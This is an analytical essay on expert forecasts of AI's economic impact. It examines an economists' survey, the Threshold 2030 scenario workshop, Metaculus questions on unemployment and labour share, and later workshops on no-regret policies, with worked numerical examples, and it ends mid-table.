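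Among these economists, disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for only 0.3%. If Cunningham were right, the second figure should be large. The ratio of more than 50 to 1 exaggerates the contrast because variance squares every distance. Measured in percentage points of growth, the ratio is about 7 to 1, which still clearly favours the survey team's view. The results are similar for 2050 (19.4% against 0.3%) and among AI experts.

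The largest share, 78.7%, reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement. Most economists don't know how fast the economy would grow, even if they were told how capable AI will be.

### Why the result may not cover explosive growth

Disagreement about the scenarios affects growth forecasts only as far as the scenarios differ in growth. Its size is approximately

spread in the probability of rapid progress × extra growth that rapid progress brings

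The probabilities that economists assign to rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and rapid progress adds about 1 percentage point to growth by 2030. Multiplying the two gives the 0.08 points in the table (0.08 × 1).

One person might give rapid AI progress a 10% chance and another a 50% chance. If both think it would add 1 percentage point to growth, their growth forecasts differ by (0.5 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.4 points, and few people would notice the disagreement. If both think it would add 20 points, their forecasts differ by 8 points, even though they still disagree by the same amount about the chance of rapid progress.

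If the surveyed economists had all expected 20 extra points of growth, their disagreement about AI would have accounted for 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 points, well above the 0.6 points from disagreement within scenarios. A hypothetical example in the paper's appendix shows the same thing with less extreme numbers. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement within them for 3.1%. So the method can produce Cunningham's answer, but it didn't in the survey because most respondents thought that even extraordinary AI would add little to growth.

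A quarter of the AI experts did forecast growth of 10% or higher in 2050 under rapid progress. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who expects at least 30% growth by 2040, says in *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that he took part as a superforecaster. But one such answer barely moves the median of 38 people. The variance decomposition also counts any growth above 10% as 10%, to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating. This is sensible when summarising a group, but it removes most of what a believer in explosive growth expects from AI. The views in the public dispute go further still. Moll and Imas cite Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they read as growth of 100% a year.

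The survey therefore can't show that Cunningham is wrong about the people whose forecasts he collected. It doesn't follow that he is right about them. Suppose that an economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks it would add 1 point to growth, while an AI insider gives it a 50% chance and thinks it would add 20. Both expect 2% growth otherwise. The table shows the forecast that each combination of beliefs produces:

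| | Adds 1 point | Adds 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of rapid progress | 2.1% (the economist) | 4% |
| 50% chance of rapid progress | 2.5% | 12% (the insider) |

If the insider persuades the economist only about AI, her forecast rises from 2.1% to 2.5%. Persuading her only about economics raises it to 4%. It reaches 12% only if she changes her mind about both, so most of the gap comes from the two disagreements in combination. People who want to narrow it would have to discuss both questions with her. If they persuaded her about only one, her forecast might change so little that she seemed not to have changed her mind.

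Moll and Imas, who accept the explosion in capabilities but not double-digit growth, show that the economic half of this disagreement is real.

### What may have tilted the answers

The dates in the survey make disagreement about AI look smaller than it is. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030, so AI that reached the rapid scenario on schedule would arrive after that period had ended. The growth forecast for 2050 also depends on how AI develops after 2030, which the scenarios don't specify. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about AI in 2045 would give different forecasts for 2050, and the variance decomposition would count this as a disagreement about economics.

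Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect. Many economists disagreed about which of the two was more likely, and the decomposition counts the resulting differences in their growth forecasts as disagreement within a scenario. This probably matters less, because the economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. Even a large shift in probability from one to the other changes forecast growth by only about 0.3 points. By a rough estimate, that would account for about 2 of the 16.1 percentage points.

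Each scenario also bundles programming, research, art and robotics, so two respondents who both imagined rapid progress could have imagined different capabilities, one with superb robots and one without. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small. In the written explanations, people who departed from a scenario mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

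Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, may have affected the growth forecasts. The forecasting page prominently displayed decades of American growth rates, and Karger and colleagues suggest this as one reason why their AI experts forecast less growth than some people in the industry. The team also asked experts to double-check any growth forecast above 30%, but said they could keep it. The question about scenarios included an anchor too. Respondents were told that an earlier panel of experts had, on average, expected 22.3% of a future panel to choose rapid progress as the best description of 2030. Anyone who moved towards that figure would have reduced the measured disagreement about AI.

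Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of research on the dangers of AI, paid for the survey. The modest growth forecasts give little reason to suspect that the study exaggerates AI's effects. A more serious problem is that only 3% of the experts finished the survey. Economists who spend eight hours on a survey about AI are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, and may take it more seriously.

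### The scenarios and AI in late 2026

AI has already reached parts of the slow scenario for 2030. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour time horizon when the survey closed in February 2026, though only on METR's tidier test tasks. AI in the slow scenario also rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, but Moll and Imas link to OpenAI's solution of a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, which now looks much too high for software and mathematics.

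Slow progress in robotics could still keep the future panel from choosing a faster scenario. Moderate progress includes taxis that can drive themselves anywhere a person can, and rapid progress includes robots that can work in any home or factory. If AI proves theorems in 2030 but can't reliably clear a table, none of the three descriptions will fit well. The panel would have to decide whether mathematics or robotics matters more, and it would then be hard to say whose forecast was correct.

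The economy has changed much less than the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market and small effects on productivity growth. When they finished most of their analysis in June 2026, investment in data centres had climbed sharply, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI.

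The surveyed economists expected this combination of fast progress in AI and little visible effect on growth. But it is weak evidence against those who expect a boom, because most of them expect the boom only once AI can do far more of the work in the economy.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, where several members of the survey team work, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of monthly questions for computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. In February 2026 the institute gave the panel a shorter version of the survey, and 231 experts answered, including 54 economists.

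| Median answer | Original survey | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, chance of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| AI experts, chance of rapid progress | 15% | 23% |
| Economists, growth to 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts, growth to 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, growth to 2050, rapid progress | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts, growth to 2050, rapid progress | 5.3% | 6.0% |

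The panel's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely, yet they forecast the same growth to 2030. This fits the arithmetic above, since if rapid progress adds only 1 percentage point to growth, making it ten percentage points more likely raises the forecast by 0.1 points. The panel answered at the end of the survey period, after several months of fast progress, and consisted of different people. Either could explain why it was more optimistic about AI, so the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind.

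The panel also included 51 computer scientists, whom the original survey left out. They gave rapid progress a median probability of 15%, slightly lower than the panel's economists did. But if it happened, they expected growth of 5.0% by 2030, compared with the economists' 3.0%. Here, too, the professions disagree more about how rapid progress would affect the economy than about how likely it is.

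In 2025 the institute asked panel members what share of a future panel would choose each scenario, but reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A member who was certain that 55% of the future panel would choose moderate progress should put the probability that it would be the most popular choice at nearly 100%, not 55%. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error. Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities from the start.

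Wording can greatly change the answers to questions like these. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a 2023 experiment in which the same institute asked people about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Wording probably affects growth forecasts less, since most people have some idea of what normal growth is. People have no such reference point for the probability of a future in which AI outperforms everyone, so a difference between 10% and 20% may not mean much.

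### Other polls of economists

Most polls of economists record agreement or disagreement instead of numbers. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) describes one that the Financial Times published in October 2026. Of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States, 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI in growth and productivity over the next ten years. This may be consistent with the median forecast of 2.5% growth, though it sounds more optimistic, because economists could call the gain significant whether they expected AI to add half a percentage point a year or five.

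The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls prominent American economists. In 2025 it asked them whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much. Nearly everyone else in the dispute also expects AI to raise productivity, including Acemoglu.

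Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports the 30 November results of the center's latest poll of macroeconomists, which it runs with the Financial Times. The economists expected growth to continue, and their most common answer was that the next recession would start in 2029 or later. They named a collapse in AI spending as its most likely cause. That could happen even if AI kept improving, because investment falls when companies run out of money or lose confidence in their returns. An economist may therefore lower her growth forecast for 2029 because of AI without changing her view of what the technology can do.

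## Threshold 2030: how a scenario workshop works

At a scenario workshop, the organisers describe one or more futures, and experts work out together what would follow in each, rather than answering separately as they would in a survey. They don't argue about which future is likely. This format suits the dispute between economists and AI policy experts because Karger and colleagues found that the two groups disagree more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how likely such AI is.

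Threshold 2030 was a two-day workshop in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024. Convergence Analysis, a small organisation that studies how to govern transformative AI, ran it with the forecasting website Metaculus. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, paid for it. *Conference Report* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) lists four aims: to learn how economists think about very rapid AI progress, to find better ways to measure AI's economic effects, to produce research questions, and to build "stronger connections & consensus between AI policy experts and leading economists".

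### Who took part

Thirty economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters attended. The summary names seventeen organisations that sent someone, only three of which are universities: MIT, Stanford and the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, where Growiec teaches. The others include OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, the United Nations and the OECD, as well as the two hosts and the funder. The summary doesn't list how many people each one sent, but university economists were probably a minority.

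The guests had also agreed to spend two days on the economics of advanced AI, which most economists would not have done in 2024. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* describes the conference as "expert field-building", so the organisers wanted to draw people into the subject as well as learn their views.

### Three descriptions of AI in 2030

Participants received three scenarios:

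| | What AI can do in 2030 | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | the same things as the language models of 2024, but better | take the initiative or act independently |
| Scenario 2 | outperform people on 95% of well-scoped tasks | combine tasks, handle many responsibilities at once or deal with people as well as a person can |
| Scenario 3 | outperform people at all cognitive work and replace them in nearly all jobs | nothing that takes only thought |

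The organisers told participants to set aside their expectations about AI progress while working on the scenarios. An economist who gives scenario 3 a 2% chance and an AI company employee who gives it 50% can then discuss what it would do to wages, a question they would never have reached if they had started with the odds. The drawback is that the exercise doesn't record their disagreement about the odds.

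Two people could still read the same scenario differently. Scenario 3 is about cognitive work, but its AI can also replace people in nearly all jobs, many of which are physical. One participant might picture a hospital with robot nurses, and another a hospital where AI has replaced only the office staff. The descriptions also omit the cost of running AI, which largely determines whether a firm would use it. Karger and colleagues' later scenarios did specify this cost.

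AI has already overtaken scenario 1, in which AI can't act independently even in 2030. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do long programming tasks without help. Anyone at the conference who took scenario 1 as the sensible middle case was planning for weaker AI than firms could buy sixteen months after the conference.

### Writing from inside a scenario

On the first day, participants did world-building exercises, in which they accepted a scenario as true and described the economy and society in it. They wrote separately so that nobody could defer to the most confident speaker.

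In scenario 2, for example, a writer might consider a law firm where AI drafts contracts better than the junior lawyers do but can't calm a nervous client or manage a case that involves tax, divorce and a family business. The writer has to decide how many juniors the firm keeps, whether its fees fall, what clients do with the money they save, and who is liable for a bad clause. This requires economists who would normally dismiss such AI to think about it in detail, and AI researchers who would normally stop at "AI can draft contracts" to think about fees, clients and courts.

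The exercises produced more than 100 pages, which Cheng and colleagues sort into eight themes. Participants expected AI to automate transport and technology jobs first, and to help skilled physical workers and people in prestigious professions more than it replaces them. They thought wealth would move towards owners of capital, technology companies and skilled professionals. Most expected the countries that lead in AI to pull ahead of the rest.

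They expected digital and knowledge-based services to get cheaper sooner than physical goods. But they pointed out that this may add little to growth if people don't buy much more of what gets cheaper. For example, if the price of legal advice halves and people buy only 10% more, spending on it falls by 45% (0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55). Moll and Imas later made a similar argument against double-digit growth.

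Other themes were further from economics. In scenario 3, AI might write most of the political agenda and leave only critical decisions to people. The law might give AI systems limited legal personality, like a company's. People whose identity depended on their work might lose their sense of purpose, and voters might demand more redistribution.

These exercises also produced the conference's best-known number, a projection of 40% unemployment in 2030. Participants projected modest unemployment in scenario 1 and 40% in scenario 3, where governments step in with a universal basic income. For comparison, the International Labour Organization projects world unemployment of about 4.9% in 2026, or 186 million people (Lennon 2026, UN News). At 40%, about 1.5 billion people in the same labour force would be unemployed.

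The 40% is the top of a range, though, and the summary doesn't give the number of people who wrote something like it. It reports only that a plurality of participants expected AI to have large, uneven effects that were negative to neutral for people. If thirty people split into three groups, a plurality could be as few as eleven.

### From clinical trials to productivity

On the second day, participants split into five groups and drew causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each group took one economic outcome and mapped what drives it, down to measurable factors.

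| Outcome | Main influences in the group's model |
|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | workers' skills, quality of AI, research, competition, how easily workers and capital move |
| Spread of AI through the economy | access to AI, regulation, implementation, cost |
| Income inequality | labour, capital, how easily AI replaces workers |
| GDP of developing countries | supply of energy and raw materials, productivity gains, lost demand for their exports |
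| Quality of life | safety, physical and mental health, economic security, environment |

Cheng and colleagues name the parts of one chain: the median length of a clinical trial in 2030, the regulation of AI in drug testing, and TFP. The chain might run as follows. Regulators decide how far drug companies may rely on AI when they test a drug, for instance to choose patients or replace some experiments. If the rules allow more use of AI, trials get shorter. Companies then learn sooner which drugs work, and the same scientists and laboratories produce more useful drugs each year, which raises TFP.

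The diagram includes trial length because it is easy to look up, whereas regulation is hard to quantify. But trial length is an imperfect measure of regulation. Suppose a trial takes 48 months, with 6 for approval, 18 for recruiting patients, and 24 for waiting to see whether the drug works. If looser rules and AI halved the time for approval and recruitment, the trial would still take 36 months, only a quarter less. Someone tracking trial length might conclude that regulators had changed little, when the real limit was how fast the disease responds to treatment.

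The link from trials to TFP could also be weak. If drug testing accounts for 0.5% of GDP and becomes a quarter cheaper, Hulten's theorem implies a TFP gain of about 0.1%. A larger gain would have to come from the new drugs themselves, which might keep more people healthy and productive. A causal diagram shows the direction of an influence but not its strength, so participants would need estimates like these to turn the diagram into a forecast.

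Even without numbers, a diagram can help two people find out what they disagree about. If an economist and an AI researcher give different forecasts for TFP, they can go through the chain together. They may find that they agree about how much AI could shorten trials and disagree only about whether regulators will allow it. A specialist in drug regulation could help with that narrower dispute.

The group on inequality used the Palma ratio, the income share of the richest 10% divided by that of the poorest 40%. If the richest 10% receive 30% of all income and the poorest 40% receive 15%, the ratio is 2. Shifting three percentage points of income from the poorest to the richest raises it to 33 ÷ 12 = 2.75. The group applied its model to a transport scenario in which self-driving cars replace drivers, a few owners take over the ride-hailing fleets, and maintaining the robots creates some new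 work. How far the ratio rises depends mainly on how many former drivers find work and what it pays.

The group on developing countries used India as its test case. It expected AI to disrupt the outsourcing industry, but thought India's many technology workers could help firms in other sectors adopt AI. Slow internet connections and the divide between cities and countryside would hold adoption back.

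Each group also forecast its measurable quantities for 2030, assuming scenario 3 had come true, and listed "critical success factors", which Cheng and colleagues equate with cruxes. But a success factor is something that has to go right for the outcome to be good, such as workers learning to use AI. Two people can agree that training matters and still give growth forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. Training is a crux for them only if one of them would change her forecast on learning how it had gone.

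Participants chose their own groups, which also made the diagrams less likely to expose disagreements. People worried about inequality could join the inequality group and work with others who shared their concern. Organisers looking for cruxes might instead pair an economist who expects 2% growth with an AI researcher who expects 20%, and have them draw one diagram together.

### Forecasts without the scenarios

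Metaculus ran the forecasting exercises, in which participants instead forecast what they actually expected to happen, using their own views about AI progress. Metaculus' *Threshold 2030 Econ Forecasting* (2024) lists ten questions, and these are the results for eight of them. The middle half is the range with a quarter of the probability below it and a quarter above it.

| Forecast for 2030 | Median | Middle half | Forecasters |
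|---|---|---|---|
| American remote workers who give AI tasks of over an hour at least three times a week | 84% | 66–93% | 20 |
| Discoveries made by AI among the ten most important AI advances of 2025–2030 | 3.8 | 1.4–7.7 | 19 |
| Current workers whom AI replaces from end to end | 9.75% | 4.3–19.9% | 15 |
| Programmers, compared with 2024 | 91.5% | 57–122% | 16 |
| Physicians, compared with 2024 | 106% | 95–120% | 17 |
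| World median income per day, in 2017 dollars | $10.80 | $7.80–15.40 | 19 |
| Labour share of world GDP | 50.7% | not given | 21 |
| World unemployment | 6.4% | not given | 24 |

The unemployment figure comes from a public copy of the question, Metaculus' *What will the total world unemployment rate be in 2030?* (2024). It fits the summary's report that participants expected a "moderate (2%) increase". That must mean roughly two percentage points, since 2% of a 5% rate would be only a tenth of a point.

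Cheng and colleagues call the economic forecasts relatively conservative. That description fits most of the medians, but the income forecast is $2.56 above the starting level, a rise of about 31%.

Participants expected the world economy to change little, but their forecasts about AI itself were much bolder. The median answer to Metaculus' *How many of the 10 most important advancements in machine learning* (2024) was nearly four, so participants thought AI would soon do a good part of the best AI research. In Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)* (2024), they expected five out of six remote workers to hand over substantial tasks to AI several times a week.

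The forecast for replaced workers shows how participants may have combined the two. The median forecast for Metaculus' question *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* was almost one in ten. If the question covers the whole world and none of the replaced workers found other work, unemployment would rise from 5% to about 14%. The median forecast for unemployment was only around 6.4%. Together, the two medians imply that about five in six replaced workers would find another job or stop looking for one, which economists would recognise as a general equilibrium effect. The five-in-six figure is rough because the two questions had partly different respondents.

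The forecasts are also very uncertain, which the medians don't show. In Metaculus' *What will be the global number of full time programmers working* (2024), the median is a loss of 8.5%, but the forecast gives a one-in-four chance that at least 43% of programming jobs disappear and a one-in-ten chance that their number grows by more than half. Metaculus merges everyone's forecasts into one, so readers can't tell whether most participants were unsure or whether a few confident pessimists disagreed with a few confident optimists.

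With 15 to 24 forecasters per question, one or two people can move these numbers noticeably. In their report on a later workshop, where an average of five or six people answered each question, Metaculus and FLI warned readers not to treat such forecasts as fully authoritative.

The public copies of the questions stayed open after the conference, and by July 2025 the Metaculus median for replaced workers was 14.1%, well above the participants' 9.75%. The median for programmers was still 91% in June 2026, after AI had become far better at programming. The middle half of the forecasts for programmers on Metaculus had also narrowed, with its lower end rising from 57% to 74%. Anyone could answer these copies, so the changes may reflect new forecasters rather than new opinions among the participants.

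### The debate about the labour share

The second day also included debates. The last was held for the whole conference, with one group arguing that labour's share of world GDP would rise by 2030 and another that it would fall.

The group that argued for a rise in the labour share said AI would spread slowly and have little effect by 2030, but this supports an unchanged share rather than a higher one. They also said the "true labor share" could rise as goods get cheaper. Lower prices make workers better off, but a general fall in prices affects GDP as well as wages, so it needn't raise the labour share. Their best argument was that AI could make workers more productive and increase competition between firms. More competition reduces profits, which could leave a larger share of income for wages.

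The opposing group said that AI was beginning to replace workers instead of complementing them, and pointed to call centres, content creation and transport. They noted that the labour share can fall even if nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. If AI raises GDP from 100 to 110 while total wages stay at 50, the labour share falls from 50% to about 45%.

Cheng and colleagues report a "convergence of opinions" towards a fairly stable labour share. Sceptics of a large change had argued that the share stayed flat through earlier upheavals such as the arrival of the internet. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because labour's share in the United States fell noticeably in the first decade of this century, as the internet was spreading. Economists still dispute how much of the fall was due to technology. *What will the global labor share of gross domestic product be* (RyanBeck, 2024) gives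 the conference's forecast as 50.7%. The two sides may well have moved towards each other during the debate, but the result would look the same if most participants had expected a stable share before it began.

### Eighty questions, and the five that participants chose

Participants also wrote more than eighty forecasting questions of their own, on subjects including wages, energy prices, tariffs, computing centres and autonomous weapons. Writing these questions forces people to be precise. "Will AI cause mass unemployment?" cannot be scored until its author chooses a country, a date, a statistic and a threshold. Two people who argue about mass unemployment may then discover that one means 8% and the other 40%.

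Asked which questions were the most important to track, participants chose these:

- the share of workers whom AI will eventually replace from end to end
- world unemployment
- the global labour share
- global median income per day
- whether AI will outperform professional forecasters

Unemployment, the labour share and median income matter a great deal, but they provide little evidence about which side is right until late in the process. Someone who expects an AI boom in the 2030s and someone who expects none could both forecast a labour share of about 51% in 2030, in which case the published figure would change neither person's mind. We would learn less about the whole economy from a quantity like the length of clinical trials, but it might change sooner.

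The question about forecasters has the opposite problem, because it may be settled too early to be informative about the economy. By July 2026, respondents to Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros* put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 98%. A single tournament victory is enough for a yes, and an AI system could win one without putting many forecasters out of work.

### How 40% and 6.4% can both be right

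The conference's central finding is the contrast between participants' stories and their forecasts. The stories described unemployment of up to 40% in 2030, but the median forecast for that year was only one or two percentage points above today's rate. Participants may have failed to take their own stories seriously, but the two numbers are not necessarily inconsistent.

Consider a participant who thinks unemployment will be 40% if scenario 3 comes true and 5% otherwise. If she gives scenario 3 a 10% chance, the mean of her forecast, which weights each outcome by its probability, is

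0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

Her median is the rate that unemployment is equally likely to be above or below. She puts 90% of her probability around 5%, so her median is also around 5%. The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, assuming that she is also slightly unsure about the exact rate in each case (a standard deviation of 1 percentage point around 5% and around 40%).

| Chance of scenario 3 | Mean unemployment | Median unemployment |
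|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 19.0% | 6.0% |
| 60% | 26.0% | 39.0% |

The median barely changes until scenario 3 becomes more likely than not, then jumps. A median of 6.4% could therefore come from someone who considers scenario 3 impossible and expects a mild recession, or from someone who gives scenario 3 about a 45% chance. A government that pays unemployment benefits would need very different budgets under these two beliefs. Even if scenario 3 has only a 10% chance, a fund that covers the median outcome falls about 40% short of the average bill.

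The wide ranges for programmers and replaced workers suggest that some participants did reason this way, since the ranges allow for extreme outcomes that the medians don't show. But the calculation proves only that the stories and forecasts are compatible, not that any given participant was consistent. A participant who gave scenario 3 a 60% chance, wrote a story for it with 40% unemployment and then forecast 6% would have contradicted herself. The summary doesn't report how likely participants thought the scenario was, so readers can't check for this.

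A simpler reason for the contrast is that it compares the most extreme story with the median forecast. Most participants may not have expected 40% unemployment, even in scenario 3. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median forecast for American unemployment in 2050 was at most 8% for both economists and AI experts, even assuming rapid AI progress.

Cheng and colleagues instead favour the explanation that participants expected infrastructure and institutions to slow the adoption of AI through 2030, even if the technology advanced quickly. This can explain the forecasts, but it makes the stories harder to understand, because they were also about 2030 and the same delays should have kept unemployment low in them. Perhaps the writers who arrived at 40% unemployment assumed that powerful AI would come well before 2030, or treated adoption as a premise of the scenario.

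Geography could also explain some of the gap. The forecasts cover the whole world, but the summary doesn't say where unemployment reaches 40%. If it reached 40% only in rich countries, these had a sixth of the world's workers, and the rate elsewhere was 5%, world unemployment would be about 11%. A 10% chance of scenario 3 would then raise the mean forecast for the world from 5% to only 5.6%. Slow adoption in poorer countries would also fit the forecast that most American remote workers will regularly delegate work to AI.

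It is also possible that participants simply didn't connect the two exercises. A story invites the writer to pick a striking outcome and make it vivid, and nobody will ever check it. A forecast on Metaculus has a date on which somebody compares it with the official figure, and for world unemployment the safest guess is usually a number close to last year's. Someone could do both tasks well without asking whether the results fit together. (Psychologists have studied what imagining a scenario does to people's judgement of how likely it is.)

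The organisers could have tested most of these explanations by asking each participant three more questions: how likely each scenario is, what unemployment would be in each, and what the mean of the overall forecast is. The groups that drew causal diagrams made forecasts for scenario 3, but these covered the quantities in their own diagrams, so they don't supply the missing numbers for everyone.

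### Whether anyone changed their mind

The forecasts can't show whether the conference changed participants' opinions, because there are none from before it to compare them with. Metaculus opened the questions on 30 and 31 October, the days of the conference, and closed the participants' versions on 21 November. The questions on unemployment, the labour share and median income opened only on the second day, after participants had spent a day writing about the scenarios.

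The published summary also combines all forecasters into one median per question, so readers can't tell whether the economists moved closer to the AI policy experts or how far apart the two groups started. If economists had forecast 5% unemployment and AI policy experts 8%, the combined median could still have been 6.4%.

Recording each person's profession and asking the same questions before and after the workshop would have taken little effort, but with thirty people it would have detected only large changes. If the changes in fifteen economists' probabilities for scenario 3 had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their average change would have a standard error of 10 ÷ √15 = 2.6 points, so an average shift of less than about 5 points could easily be chance. A separate group of economists who answered twice without attending would also have been useful, because people revise their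 views of AI whenever a new model comes out.

Cheng and colleagues describe an "opportunity for expert consensus" on what governments should do in an economy transformed by AI, and a "glaring lack" of research on concrete policies. They don't claim that the conference produced consensus. Later workshops addressed policy directly.

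## Workshops that look for policies to suit several futures

An economist who gives very fast AI progress a 10% chance and an AI researcher who gives it 40% may never agree on a forecast, but they might both want unemployment benefits that arrive quickly. Some scenario workshops look for this kind of agreement by asking what governments and companies should do now to prepare for the futures described. An action that makes sense in every future is often called a "no-regret" policy.

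Three workshops in Washington went about this differently. RAND, a large American research organisation, ran the first with the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions. The Windfall Trust, which works to prepare societies for AI's economic effects, organised the other two. It held the second at the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, and the third with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with unions and civil society groups.

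| Workshop | Participants | Futures | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and Long Run Institute, June 2024 | 12, including business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress | two good ones in 2045 | backcasting before and after a history lesson | broad policy themes |
| Windfall Trust at the Peterson Institute, June 2026 | over 40, from economics, technology and public policy | one troubled one in 2030 | discussion of the scenario | predictions of its social effects |
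| Partnership on AI and Windfall Trust, July 2026 | 46, from AI companies, unions, civil society and international bodies | a slow and a fast one in 2030 | backcasting, then voting | a list of favoured proposals |

### Backcasting from 2045

In backcasting, participants start from a described future and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. Suppose that in 2045 a public fund pays every American adult $5,000 a year. At a return of 4%, it needs $125,000 per adult. If the government pays in for fifteen years, it has to start by 2030 and, ignoring what the money earns in that time, contribute about $8,300 per adult each year. For 270 million adults, that is $2.2 trillion a year, or over 7% of today's GDP. Neither the start date nor the cost is obvious from the description of 2045.

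*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) gives other reasons for the method. A fixed end point leaves fewer paths to consider, and people who imagine themselves in 2045 are less tied to current trends. The method also gets them to ask what they want to happen instead of what is most likely.

At the RAND workshop, two groups each received a different future. In the first, robots do 95% of daily tasks, citizens vote directly on public decisions through an AI tool, and the world economy is twenty times as large. In the second, people with and without AI implants live together and work ten hours a week. Participants imagined that in 2045 they had written a best-selling book about how the world reached their group's future, and a technology journalist interviewed a member of each group about it. Over lunch, participants heard about three episodes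 from economic history: machines that displaced workers, the slow and uneven gains from electricity, and the monopolies of around 1900. They then revised their paths to the assigned futures.

The first group spent much of the morning questioning its scenario, in which the economy grows twentyfold in twenty years. That is 16% a year, far more than most economists think possible. Participants pointed out that new technology hasn't always raised productivity and that several large countries face shrinking populations. The organisers had set forecasting aside, but the dispute over forecasts returned as an argument about whether the scenario was plausible. Lempert and colleagues suggest letting participants write their own futures next time, which would probably take a second day.

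After lunch, both groups moved on to institutions and regulation. Lempert and colleagues think the history lesson helped, but the groups may have run out of objections by then. The organisers did no formal evaluation. They recommend surveying participants before and after future workshops, and comparing groups that hear the history with groups that don't.

Historical examples may also favour one side of the debate. All the lunchtime examples came from the 19th and early 20th centuries, when technologies took decades to spread, and AI may not follow that pattern. In the afternoon, the first group argued that AI would be less transformational than some people expect.

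The workshop's policy themes were greater government expertise in AI, new approaches to monopoly, and international cooperation. Few people on either side would object to these, but they are too general to help a government decide what to do first.

### One future at the Peterson Institute

In the Windfall Trust's scenario for the Peterson Institute session, economic growth has nearly doubled by 2030. Underemployment (working fewer hours than one wants or in a job below one's skills) has risen from 8% to 14%, and it affects college graduates too. According to the Windfall Trust's own newsletter, policymakers at the session predicted more unrest and fewer births, and expected that retraining would not be enough. It also reports open discussion of a universal basic income, taxes on AI firms and state-owned investment funds, known as sovereign wealth funds.

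If normal growth is 2%, the scenario's growth is a little under 4%, slightly less than Moll and Imas's baseline and far below what many AI insiders expect. The scenario therefore works well for joint discussion, because economists don't have to accept explosive growth to discuss it and AI researchers can treat it as an early stage of a larger change.

However, a workshop that considers only one future can't show whether a policy suits several. Retraining might be too little in that future but the best use of money in a milder one. More extreme scenarios also tend to move the discussion away from particular policies. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes a session on a world where AI could replace every job by 2030. Participants arrived thinking about unemployment insurance and retraining, and left asking what human participation in the economy is for.

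RAND has run many more sessions of this type. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games about AI-driven crises, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that job losses could overwhelm existing safety nets. This agreement is less impressive because the organisers began every game with a crisis, but players could still have concluded that existing programmes would cope.

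The Windfall Trust has also taken its workshops to other countries. It co-organised an invitation-only workshop in Zurich, which RegHorizon's *AI and the Swiss Economy* describes, and scheduled another with the Bank of Korea for 8 July 2026.

### A vote on two futures

The workshop of 29 and 30 July 2026 came closest to a real search for no-regret policies. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* (2026) describes the workshop's two scenarios for 2030, which draw partly on OECD work. In the slow scenario, AI improves at a decreasing pace and mostly affects knowledge work. People get fewer hours and less predictable pay, but the unemployment rate hardly reflects this. In the fast scenario, progress in both AI and robotics speeds up, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the gains go mainly to people who own assets.

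Participants worked backwards from both futures to identify what should start in 2026. Some groups discussed the United States and others the rest of the world. Each group began with the organisers' list of proposals, changed and extended it, then voted on which proposals were most promising.

A vote gives quiet participants as much weight as talkative ones, but the result depends on the question. Suppose twenty people vote on whether each of three proposals is right for each future:

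| Proposal | Votes, slow future | Votes, fast future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Free public services for everyone | 7 | 17 | 24 |
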